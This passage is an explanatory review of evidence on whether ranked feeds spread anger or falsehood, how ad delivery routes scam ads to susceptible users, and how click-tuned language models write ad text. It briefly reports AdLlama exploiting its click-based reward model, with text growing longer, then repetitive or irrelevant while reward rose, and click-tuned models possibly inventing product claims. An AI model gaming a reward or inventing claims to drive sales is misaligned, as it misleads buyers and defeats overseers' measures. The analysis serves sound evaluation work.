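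To learn whether a ranked feed shows people more falsehoods than a chronological one, an evaluator only needs to collect both feeds and have fact-checkers label the posts, even though other designs are better for finding causes. But this can take a lot of labeling. If 1% of posts in the chronological feed and 1.5% in the ranked feed were false, fact-checkers would have to judge about 7,700 posts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if many of the posts came from the same few users. Researchers usually avoid this work by rating the websites that posts link to, but that method can't assess posts without links.

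### The Twitter audit of February 2023

The best-known audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), combines the first two designs. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023, all of whom said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 people. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed, covering the screen so that nobody saw the posts early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these posts in random order, without being told which feed each post came from.

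The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They express each difference in standard deviations (SD) of the chronological feed:

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the post | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity (hostility towards the opposing political side) | +0.24 |
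| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants more posts like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants more posts like this, political posts only | −0.18 |

If two bell curves are 0.47 SD apart, a random draw from the higher one will be larger than a random draw from the lower one 63% of the time. At 0.06 SD, this falls to 52%, barely above chance.

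Users rated the ranked feed's posts slightly higher overall than the newest posts, and only its political posts lower, so these numbers support a narrower complaint than people often draw from them. The gain is tiny for a system that could choose from far more posts than the ten newest, and Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. In the terms of the selection model, the ranking gained much less user value than it could have, and lost some on politics.

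Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same posts, ranked by stated preference. Each participant had rated about 20 different posts, and a post scored 1 if they wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring posts made up the feed, with ties broken at random. It contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and animosity than the engagement-ranked feed.

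Most of the improvement on the last two counts came from showing readers fewer posts from their political opponents, which reduced hostility towards readers' own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same, and readers' opinions of either side were not detectably different from those under the engagement ranking. A feed can therefore match what people say they want and become more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without animosity, the feed had much less hostility and no longer tilted towards the reader's own side. Both versions drew on only 20 posts, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, so they are a poor guide to what a platform could find in its full pool. Polite posts from political opponents may have been rare among those 20.

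The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in a national survey, and answering questions about 20 posts in a row is not much like scrolling. Readers also judged how angry or hostile each post's author was, and partisans may see hostility where others don't. The researchers checked this by having the language model GPT-4 answer the same questions, and the results were broadly the same. Nobody checked whether the posts were true, so the audit is evidence that the feed was divisive and that its political posts didn't match what users wanted, but not that it was inaccurate.

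A later analysis of the same data comes a little closer to measuring accuracy. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) looked at which accounts gained from the ranking. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of the 376 saw each account. Six news organisations, including the Associated Press and BBC World, were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, but none of the six was in the top ten in the ranked feeds. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, reached 94 participants in the chronological feeds and 179 in the ranked ones.

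Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than left-leaning ones, but this advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified and whether Musk had replied to or reposted it. The ranking may have favoured agitating posts and accounts Musk had interacted with, rather than a political side. Fewer posts from news organisations could make the feed less accurate, since they usually check what they publish, but that depends on what replaced those posts.

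### Switching the ranking on and off

A post that briefly makes someone feel worse about their opponents may have no effect a month later. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested this by replacing the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to the review, the chronological feeds showed more political content, but fewer uncivil posts and fewer posts from like-minded sources. The results, published in 2023, showed that people used the platforms less without the ranking, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

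One experiment on Facebook removed reshared posts from people's feeds, and a related one reduced the number of posts from like-minded sources. Neither measurably changed people's opinions.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment on active American users of X, recruited through the polling company YouGov. X let people choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers needed no help from the company. They randomly assigned participants to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, roughly three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment could test the effects of both starting and stopping use of the ranked feed.

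| Outcome, in standard deviations | Ranking switched on (1,206 people) | Ranking switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | No detectable effect |
| Belief that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | No detectable effect |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | No detectable effect |
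| Partisanship and polarisation | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

Each column compares people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there. The changes are small by the usual conventions, as co-author Philine Widmer told PsyPost (2026), but they took only seven weeks, and people use such feeds for years. The group in the right-hand column was three times the size of the other, so a lack of participants doesn't explain its null results.

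Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, and those follows remain when the ranking is turned off. After the experiment, a chronological feed would have shown these people 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it showed people who had used one throughout. Someone who has used a ranked feed for years already follows such accounts and keeps seeing their posts after switching to a chronological feed.

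This also explains how the Meta result can be true without showing that ranking is harmless. Meta's participants were already used to ranked feeds, so the experiment could measure only the effect of switching ranking off, which had no detectable effect on X either. In both studies, the feed did not change polarisation over weeks or months. Their results differ only on whether ranking can change opinions about policy and current events, which Meta's design could not settle. The audit by Milli and colleagues is consistent with both studies because it measured reactions to single posts, and those reactions may fade or be too weak to change a person's general view of their opponents.

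The explanation is uncertain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these traits did not remove the asymmetry, but these people may differ in ways that no survey recorded, such as a stronger wish to control what they see. Facebook in 2020 also differed from X in 2023 as a platform and had a different owner.

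All of these experiments change the feeds of a few people while everyone else keeps the ranked feed. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulated what would happen if everyone's feed changed. They fitted a model to five years of Italian users' retweets of politicians and news outlets, then replaced the platform's selection with a chronological feed. In every month they simulated, users spread their attention over more sources, and the audiences of different sources overlapped more. Retweets fell modestly. An experiment on individuals couldn't detect this change, because it is a change in how audiences are distributed across sources, not in what any one person believes. This is only a simulation, though, and even before the intervention, its model showed a more segregated debate than the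 real one.

A test of a feed should include new users, or users who have avoided the ranking, as well as established ones. An experiment that only takes the ranking away from long-standing users can find no effect even if the ranking has already changed whom they follow and what they think. A shift in political opinion also doesn't measure accuracy, since true information can move people to the right or the left.

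### Whether ranked feeds spread falsehood

In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) looked directly for falsehood during the US midterm elections of November 2022. They created 20 Twitter accounts. Each account started by following a Senate candidate, then added accounts that its contacts retweeted or that Twitter suggested. Of the 18 accounts that produced complete data, five ended up following mostly left-leaning accounts, five mostly right-leaning ones, and eight a mixture.

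Twice a day for 24 days, software recorded the first 50 posts in each account's ranked and chronological feeds, about 90,000 posts in total. The accounts never liked or shared anything, so the results show how the system ranked posts when its only data about each user was the list of accounts they followed. The researchers matched the posts against 135 false, misleading or unsupported stories about the election, such as the rumour that marking a ballot with a Sharpie pen invalidates it. They also checked links against a list of websites that often fail fact-checks.

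| Accounts followed | Feed | Sessions with at least one election rumour | Unreliable links as a share of all posts | Unreliable links as a share of all links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly left-leaning | Chronological | 2.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| | Ranked | 0.4% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| Mixed | Chronological | 2.6% | 2.5% | 11.0% |
| | Ranked | 6.0% | 1.3% | 20.0% |
| Mostly right-leaning | Chronological | 14.2% | 5.8% | 31.5% |
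| | Ranked | 28.3% | 0.7% | 29.3% |

The ranked feed doubled the share of right-leaning accounts' sessions that contained a rumour, from 34 of 240 to 68. The changes for the other two groups were too small to rule out chance. Who an account followed mattered at least as much as the ranking, since even in the chronological feeds right-leaning accounts were shown rumours more than five times as often as left-leaning ones.

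The two columns on links appear to contradict each other because ranked feeds contained far fewer links of every kind, including links to unreliable sites. Among the links that remained, the unreliable share was higher for left-leaning and mixed accounts and about the same for right-leaning ones. Unreliable links made up a smaller share of all posts in ranked feeds, so the ranking reduced users' exposure to them. The share of links is the better measure of whether the ranking puts unreliable sources ahead of reliable ones when it does show a link. Some of these percentages rest on few cases. The ranked feeds of the left-leaning accounts contained 157 links in total, 14 of them unreliable.

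The rumour count covers any post about one of the 135 stories, so it could include posts that mock or correct a rumour as well as false ones. There were only five right-leaning accounts, so the doubling needs to be repeated before anyone treats it as a general property of the feed.

Other studies of sources suggest that ranking does no harm or even helps. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook, the ranked feed showed people a smaller share of content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one. But Duskin and colleagues note that Facebook was using temporary measures around the election, which may have produced the difference. A three-week study of Twitter users by Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the ranked feed contained less news, and that its news came from less extreme and slightly more trustworthy sources. Both studies rated websites and did not adjust for the drop in links,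 so they could have missed falsehoods in ordinary posts.

Gauthier and colleagues recorded a similar drop in news on X in 2023. Posts from news outlets made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the ranked one. The ranked feed had more entertainment (52%, up from 42%) and more posts from political activists (27%, up from 22%). Accuracy may well suffer when an activist's version of an event replaces a news report about it, whereas a joke in the same slot only leaves the reader less informed. Finding out which happened would require fact-checking the posts.

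Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, suggest how X's scoring could favour falsehood. X adds up its predictions, so many likes can make up for a lack of replies. Li and Gao treat likes and reposts as instant reactions and replies as considered ones. In a collection of posts about the 2024 election, they compared posts with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of engagement for posts linking to low-credibility sites and 46% for posts linking to high-credibility ones. Scoring that lets likes and reposts make up for missing replies would therefore help the low-credibility posts.

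Lowering the weight a feed gives to replies can widen the lead of a post that draws instant reactions, as two invented posts show. The first has a 30% chance of a like, a 10% chance of a repost and a 0.5% chance of a reply. The second has chances of 10%, 2% and 1.4%. Multiplying each chance by X's 2023 weights (0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply) and adding the results gives 0.318 for the first post and 0.259 for the second. By August 2026 X had cut the reply weight to 5, which changes the scores to 0.275 and 0.140.

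To estimate the size of the effect, Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking and simulated how posts spread. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. A rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did reduce their exposure. The result held in 46 variations of the simulation, but these can't test the underlying assumption that replies are a sign of thought. X's former head of product blamed angry replies for ragebait. If he is right, posts can get many replies because they are outrageous, and requiring replies would favour them. Li and Gao also judged a post's credibility by the site it links to rather than by what it claims.

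The evidence that ranking spreads falsehood is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it spreads anger. It comes mainly from one group of five accounts in 2022 and a simulation, while several other results were null or favourable to ranking. The most direct test would be to have fact-checkers judge posts taken at random from both feeds, but none of these studies did that.

### What the large feeds are tuned for in 2026

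Most of these tests concern Twitter or X between 2022 and 2024, and the system has changed since. When X published new code in January 2026, it said it had removed every hand-engineered feature and most of its rules of thumb. A model based on Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, now makes the predictions, but the target is still engagement. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about 60 predictions in the August version.

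The kinds of engagement the feed is tuned for have also changed. When Twitter first published its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute saw it as a good sign that the formula did not seem to predict whether someone would pause on a post while scrolling. People slow down for trashy posts they would never like or share, so a feed tuned for pauses will show more of them. The 2026 model does predict how many seconds a viewer will spend looking at a post. An audit of the 2023 feed therefore can't show how the present one behaves, even if both are tuned for engagement.

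Reading the code does not replace a new audit. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X released in 2025. They traced the finished feed back through every component that contributed to it, until they either understood the component or reached something X had left out. They found 13 such omissions, including models, lists of labels and settings. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and the use of Grok to label and moderate posts added to the difficulty because its prompts and weights were missing.

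They also found code from 2023 that the running system no longer used. It contained 36 references to settings that a less careful reader would have taken for part of the current feed. The 2025 code set a default multiplier of 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, but X could override it on its servers without changing the published code, so the feed may have used a different value.

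X's published weights include no term for truth, but a separate model could still label false posts and a filter could remove them. If the release omits that model, readers can't tell whether it exists or how well it works. The August 2026 weights fill in some of what the 2025 code lacked, but they don't give readers a way to check this.

TikTok has not published comparable ranking weights, but its engineers report how they judge new versions. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), which is unrelated to X, describes a system that finds candidate videos for TikTok's feed. The engineers launched two versions after A/B tests and give the results as changes in engagement. Over the two launches, engagement with the targeted categories of video rose by about 4.1%, and general engagement by 0.0111%. The tests were precise enough to detect a rise that small, but the report gives no accuracy measure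 beside these figures.

Less is public about Meta's feeds. Bekavac and Mayer quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling investors that the company was merging language models with the recommendation systems behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its ads. A model that can read posts might recognise false claims, which a model that uses only clicks can't do, but it might equally get better at predicting which false claims people will share. In the quoted statement, Zuckerberg describes how Meta will make its predictions but doesn't say what it will reward.

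## Testing ad delivery

An ad system tuned for conversions shows each ad to the people it predicts will respond. The people who respond to a fraudulent ad are its victims, so the better the system predicts responses, the better it finds victims. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the system measuring who is gullible.

### How response prediction finds victims

Suppose two advertisers each bid $20 for a sign-up. One is an honest savings fund and the other is a fake investment scheme with an invented celebrity endorsement. Half the viewers are wary of such schemes and half are trusting. If we set aside the quality term for now, the auction multiplies each bid by the predicted response rate.

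| Viewer | Honest fund | Fake scheme | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 0.4% × $20 = $0.08 | 0.1% × $20 = $0.02 | Honest fund |
| Trusting | 0.4% × $20 = $0.08 | 1.5% × $20 = $0.30 | Fake scheme |

Out of 1,000 viewers, the 500 trusting ones all see the ad for the fake scheme, and on average 7.5 of them sign up. If the platform tossed a coin for each viewer instead, it would show the ad just as often, but half of those views would go to wary people and only 4 viewers would sign up on average. Prediction nearly doubles the number of victims without showing the ad more often, so a test that only counts scam ads would miss the effect.

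To protect the trusting viewers, the platform would have to cut the fake scheme's score by more than 22 cents, or nearly three-quarters. A 10-cent penalty would be enough for a viewer with the average response rate of 0.8%, but not for the trusting viewers. Even a 25-cent penalty fails once the fraudster raises its bid from $20 to just over $22, which it can easily afford if each victim loses thousands of dollars. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that giving quality more weight in a ranking moves sales away from low-quality sellers and benefits consumers. However, the model assumes that quality is public, so it doesn't cover fraudsters who hide theirs.

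Clicks then make the problem worse. Suppose the system initially treats each viewer as having clicked one such ad out of 100. If a viewer clicks the first one she sees, the estimate becomes 2 in 101, and the ad's score for her roughly doubles. She would have to ignore the next 99 to bring the estimate back to 1%, and meanwhile the ad's higher score helps it win more auctions, giving her more chances to click. Real systems use far more information, but when a victim clicks, the click looks the same as a satisfied customer's.

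### Separating the optimiser from the other causes

A scam ad reaches a victim because a dishonest advertiser made it, the platform failed to stop it, and the optimiser, which predicts responses and picks viewers, selected that person. The optimiser's share of the harm is the harm the ads do now minus the harm they would do if the platform showed them to random members of each advertiser's chosen audience. In the example, that is 3.5 of the 7.5 victims.

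Only a platform could run this experiment on real scam ads, and it would have to knowingly let them reach users. None of the studies below used real scam ads, so they provide only limited evidence of how much harm the optimiser causes.

### Meta's internal documents

The most detailed evidence from inside a platform is in Meta documents that Reuters described in stories from November and December 2025, which The Pulitzer Prizes has since republished. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents "present a selective view".

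| In the documents | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Meta projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate ads; the true figure was lower, but Stone did not give it |
| Users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which earned about $7 billion a year | User reports of scam ads fell by 58% in 18 months, and Meta removed over 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025 |
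| Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged less certain cases more through "penalty bids" | Penalty bids make suspicious advertisers less competitive; in tests, scam reports fell and so, slightly, did revenue |
| In the first half of 2025, the team vetting advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |

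The 10.1% is a poor measure of inaccurate advertising because it includes ads for illegal gambling and banned products, which may be truthful. The $7 billion is a better measure, and is about 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports Meta's statement that fraud brings in less than 10% of revenue, which is compatible with both figures. It also reports that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, while Meta removed 134 million. But removals rise both when a platform has more fraud and when it catches more, so the comparison is weak evidence of which platform is safer.

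The 95% threshold leaves a lot of fraud running. If 100 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent, about 90 are frauds, and all 100 stay. If Meta could only ban an advertiser or do nothing, the threshold would make sense only if wrongly banning one honest advertiser were as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. Large advertisers also got more chances. Reuters found that a small advertiser could stay until Meta had flagged it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes.

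The 0.15% limit came to about $135 million, or 4% of what the higher-risk ads earned in six months. The team could have removed ads that earned more than that if the limit applied to the net loss, because honest advertisers would have bought some of the freed slots.

According to Meta's staff in the documents, users who click on a scam ad tend to get more scam ads, because the system tries to match ads to interests. This confirms the loop described above but doesn't show how large the effect is. An outsider could measure it by running accounts that differ only in what they click. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) uses a similar method to study how the type of interaction affects the ads on TikTok.

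Penalty bids lower suspected fraudsters' chances in the ad auction without removing them from it. If scam reports fell as a result, the auction had been adding to users' exposure, but Reuters doesn't give the size of the penalty or the fall. Reports are also a weak measure of exposure. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages, and people who get no answer may stop reporting.

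The best evidence on enforcement comes from Meta's Chinese advertisers, who spent over $18 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of that money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. An internal document linked the pause in this work to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg). Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its disbanding but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

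About half of the problem therefore went away under stricter enforcement, with no reported change to the optimiser. The later rise is harder to interpret, because Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies around the time it disbanded the team. The figures do not show how the optimiser distributed the ads that got through. An earlier internal study, reported by the newsletter Indicator, found that nearly 30% of ads from China-based advertisers broke at least one policy, though that is a share of ads, not of revenue.

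Meta left flagged ads from its main Chinese agencies running until a person had checked them, which could take days. The optimiser kept delivering the ads during that time, and according to one document, the delay was long enough for scammers to get "massive impressions".

Meta's tests of advertiser verification show that its ad delivery system can shift scam ads from one country to another without anyone deciding to. Where the law required identity checks, as in Taiwan and Singapore, scam ads fell by as much as 29%. But many fraudsters advertise in several countries at once, and when one country blocked their ads, Meta's system showed them more often in the others. According to a March 2025 document, the harm moved along with the revenue. A test in one country can therefore overstate how much fraud a rule removes worldwide. Taiwan's digital ministry reported falls of 96% in investment scams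 and 94% in impersonation, but Taiwan had also introduced fines, its own AI system for scanning ads and a portal for reporting them.

**Searching for scams.** According to the documents, Japanese regulators used to look for scams by searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of its ads. Meta's staff worked out which search terms the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Stone said this wasn't misleading because Meta also removed the ads from its platforms. Even so, an auditor who uses the obvious search terms will find fewer scams than a typical user sees. Auditors can avoid this bias by recording the ads that Meta shows to real users.

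Meta had planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta was still failing to protect users. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of deceptive ads had produced billions of impressions in the EU, and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). The Commission counted ad views, not revenue, so its figures can't show whether Meta is near its 6% target.

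The Commission suggests fixes such as verifying advertisers, making scams easier to report, training reviewers and exchanging warnings with banks. None of these enforcement measures would change how the optimiser chooses who sees each ad. If Meta verified advertisers only in the EU, its system might send the blocked ads to other countries, as it did after Taiwan's rule.

### Who sees deceptive ads

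For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), Ali, Goetzen and colleagues recorded the ads that 132 US Facebook users saw on their computers. Each took part for three months between November 2021 and September 2022. Annotators classified more than 32,000 ads. They checked suspicious ones by visiting the advertised website and looking up reviews of the seller, so the study measured something close to accuracy, which most audits of feeds don't do.

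Only 1.8% of the ads were deceptive, but 36 participants received 80% of the views of these ads. For neutral ads, 80% of the views were spread across 60 participants. In surveys, participants said they disliked 49% of the deceptive ads they were asked about and 29% of the neutral ones, so a quality term based on viewers' dislike would miss about half of the deceptive ads.

To separate the platform's role from the advertisers', Ali and colleagues looked at ads with no targeting, which any American adult on Facebook could have seen. If one group still sees more of these, the advertiser's choice of audience can't be the reason. The table gives the differences in percentage points. The first column of figures uses each person's share of all the ads they saw, and the second uses their share of untargeted ads alone. "Problematic" covers deceptive ads, clickbait, products that Facebook may prohibit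 and sensitive products such as loans.

| Comparison | All ads | Ads without targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Born before 1980, problematic ads | +5.1 | +7.7 |
| Born before 1980, clickbait | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| Born before 1980, deceptive ads | +1.1 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Hispanic participants, deceptive ads | +0.5 (not significant) | +2.8 |

The study is good evidence that Facebook's delivery sent older people more clickbait. For deceptive ads, the estimate for older people is the same in both columns, but in the smaller sample it is too uncertain to rule out chance, and advertisers had also aimed such ads at older users. The result for Hispanic participants is large relative to the 1.4% baseline, but it is based on only 16 people. It is also one of 36 differences the researchers estimated for untargeted ads, and there was roughly a 30% chance that at least one would look this significant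 by luck.

Ali and colleagues report that 22% of the problematic ads had no specific targeting, and infer that delivery played a significant part in who saw them. The 22% doesn't measure how much of the harm the optimiser caused, because the optimiser also picks viewers within targeted audiences, and even random delivery would have shown the untargeted ads to someone. Untargeted ads were about as common in the whole collection, at 21%. The study recorded who saw the ads but didn't measure who lost money.

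Competition between advertisers can produce the same pattern without any prediction of who will respond. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of two advertisers, one targeting only women and the other targeting everybody. The first drives up the price of reaching women, so the second reaches mostly men. If reputable brands compete hardest for young people, scammers may reach older people because they are cheaper to reach. Ali and colleagues had no data on advertisers' budgets and couldn't test this.

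A better design runs two ads that differ only in content, at the same time, for the same audience and with the same budget. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) uses such pairs to separate the effect of the platform's algorithm from that of the advertiser's targeting. Both ads face the same competitors, so a consistent difference in who sees them comes from how the system treats their content.

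To study deception, an auditor could pair a plain headline with an exaggerated one and link both to the same honest page. Each ad would need about 3,800 views to detect a rise from 30% to 33% in the share of views going to people over 60. This need not cost much. A Reuters reporter with a budget of about $300 placed ads on Meta's platforms suggesting returns of 10% a week, and they reached more than 20,000 people. His test showed that enforcement had failed, but it couldn't show what the optimiser did because there was no honest ad for comparison.

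Paired ads show who receives a given ad, but not the mix of ads a given person receives. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of the ads TikTok shows to minors, rejects the method for that reason. To study people who repeatedly see scams, an evaluator would also need recordings like those of Ali and colleagues.

Ads are also only one route to fraud. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), a study of ads that imitate news articles, cites data from millions of devices on visits to 607,000 scam websites. Only 13.3% of users had followed an ad there. Meta's staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the US, but that estimate includes activity such as free listings and fake profiles, which don't go through the ad auction.

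### Whether targeted ads lead to worse purchases

A legal ad can still send people to a worse shop or a higher price. In *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022) asked 487 people to collect display ads from websites they visited, then compared 1,169 advertised products with similar ones found through an online search. Sellers with an F, the lowest grade the Better Business Bureau gives American companies, were more common among the ads. The advertised sellers also had slightly lower average customer reviews, at 3.41 stars compared with 3.53.

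The results on price are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. Similar products cost about 10% less in the search results than in the ads. But for 609 products that several sellers offered, buying through the ad cost 7.75% less than the average price on the first page of results and 7.9% more than the cheapest.

The researchers repeated the experiment a year later and again found lower-quality sellers among the ads (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2024, *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*). People had found targeted products more relevant than random ones, but this difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for products they had already searched for. Jiang, in *Discussion "Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare"*, adds that prices in the ads were on average 25% higher than in search results. The researchers estimate that targeted ads left people better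 off than random products did, but worse off than searching did. They warn that this may not hold for ads on social media.

These experiments can't show that matching ads to people caused the difference in seller quality. The random products came from ads that other participants had seen, so the sellers in the two groups were the same on average by design. The gap between ads and search must come from which sellers buy display ads and win the auctions, but the experiments don't measure how much the auctions contributed. Large sellers dominate search results, so small ones may advertise because they have few other ways to be seen, and an unfamiliar shop isn't necessarily dishonest.

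The same caution applies to shopping sites. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports that sponsored products had lower ratings and fewer reviews than unsponsored ones in the same position on the page. It does not conclude that the sponsored products were worse, because ratings are an unreliable guide to quality and sellers may advertise newer products to make them known.

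More accurate prediction would not necessarily improve what people buy. *Targeted Advertising as an Implicit Recommendation and Personal Data Optout* (2023) models consumers who take a targeted ad as a sign that the product suits them, which gives the advertiser a reason to also show the ad to people the product doesn't suit. Because of this incentive, when prices are fixed, consumers still receive ads for bad products and buy some by mistake even if the prediction is perfect. They can still be better off overall, because the ads also reach people who benefit.

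## Testing models that write ads or sell

Unlike an ad delivery system, which only chooses among existing ads, a language model tuned on clicks or sales writes new ones, so it can make a false claim that no advertiser thought of. It is also easier to test than a feed, because an evaluator can list the facts about a product on one page and check the text against them. The companies behind the two largest systems described here have published click rates but no such comparison.

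### Ad text trained on clicks

Meta offers advertisers a tool that uses a language model to suggest variations on the ad text they type, and they pick up to five versions to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained one such model, AdLlama, on the click rates of past ads.

Advertisers often submit several texts for one ad, with the same image, title and targeting, so Meta could compare ads that differed only in wording. It treated the text with the higher click rate as the preferred one. After dropping texts with fewer than 2,000 views, Meta had about 7 million pairs, all written by people, and fitted a reward model to them with the Bradley–Terry formula. Its delivery system had decided who saw each text, so some of the differences in clicks may reflect the audience rather than the wording.

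On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with more clicks about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy is low partly because click rates are noisy. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 views, the worse one will get more clicks about a third of the time.

An optimiser can easily exploit a score this rough. AdLlama tended to write longer and longer text, so Meta added a penalty proportional to length to the usual training objective. Even so, later in training the text became repetitive or irrelevant while the reward kept rising. Meta therefore used an earlier version of the model, which it chose with the help of a small set of human preference ratings and a second reward model trained on different data. These checks can catch text that reads badly, but a fluent false claim could pass both, because the reward model predicts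 clicks and the ratings record what people prefer.

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to AdLlama or to an older model that had learned to imitate good ads without using click rates. The AdLlama group's click rate was 6.7% higher, roughly 3.3% against 3.1% (p = 0.03). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but could be tiny. That group also created 18.5% more ad variations. Meta used clicks as a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to train on.

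The experiment shows that tuning on clicks raises clicks, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports any measure of accuracy. The supplement mentions, without figures, that the older model's training data included machine-written ads with "higher hallucination rates" (more invented content) than the human-written ones. AdLlama started from that older model and receives only what the advertiser typed about a product, so it could invent details, and its reward would not penalise them unless they reduced clicks. The advertiser, who usually knows the product, has to select each text before it runs. But nobody has published how often advertisers reject false suggestions, or how often they accept them because they sound good.

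*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that writes product titles for a large Chinese shopping platform. The team, mostly at Alibaba, tested a million machine-written titles against the existing human-written ones for two weeks. Titles that beat the human version became training examples. To reduce the effect of noise, the team repeated the experiment and halved the weight of any pair of titles whose ranking changed. Since late 2024, the tuned titles have had a click rate 1.11% above the human-written ones across the platform. In an earlier test, titles from an untuned model given only a simple prompt got 9.83% fewer clicks than human-written ones.

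This model receives the product's data, and its prompt forbids made-up details such as prices and endorsements. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether its titles follow this rule. In one of their examples, the human-written title for a heated knee massager advertises warmth and joint care, while the tuned model's title advertises adjustable temperature and free herbal pads. Both of the tuned model's details may be in the product data, but the paper doesn't print it, so readers can't tell whether the model invented them.

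Unsupported claims in ads are not difficult to measure. For *Design Your Ad* (2026), human reviewers rejected any ad text with a selling point that was not on a fixed list. They rejected one for a children's study device because it promised "Blue Light Protection" when the list said only "Smart Eye Care Mode". The check is strict, since the device may really filter blue light, but the model had no grounds for the claim. The published score also counts texts rejected for poor readability, so it doesn't show how many were rejected for adding selling points.

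*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes an online shop that based its ad text on live product data and checked the text with fixed rules and a language model. The shop reports fewer errors and more clicks and sales. This suggests that a seller can improve both accuracy and clicks, though it doesn't show what tuning on clicks alone would do.

### Moloch's Bargain

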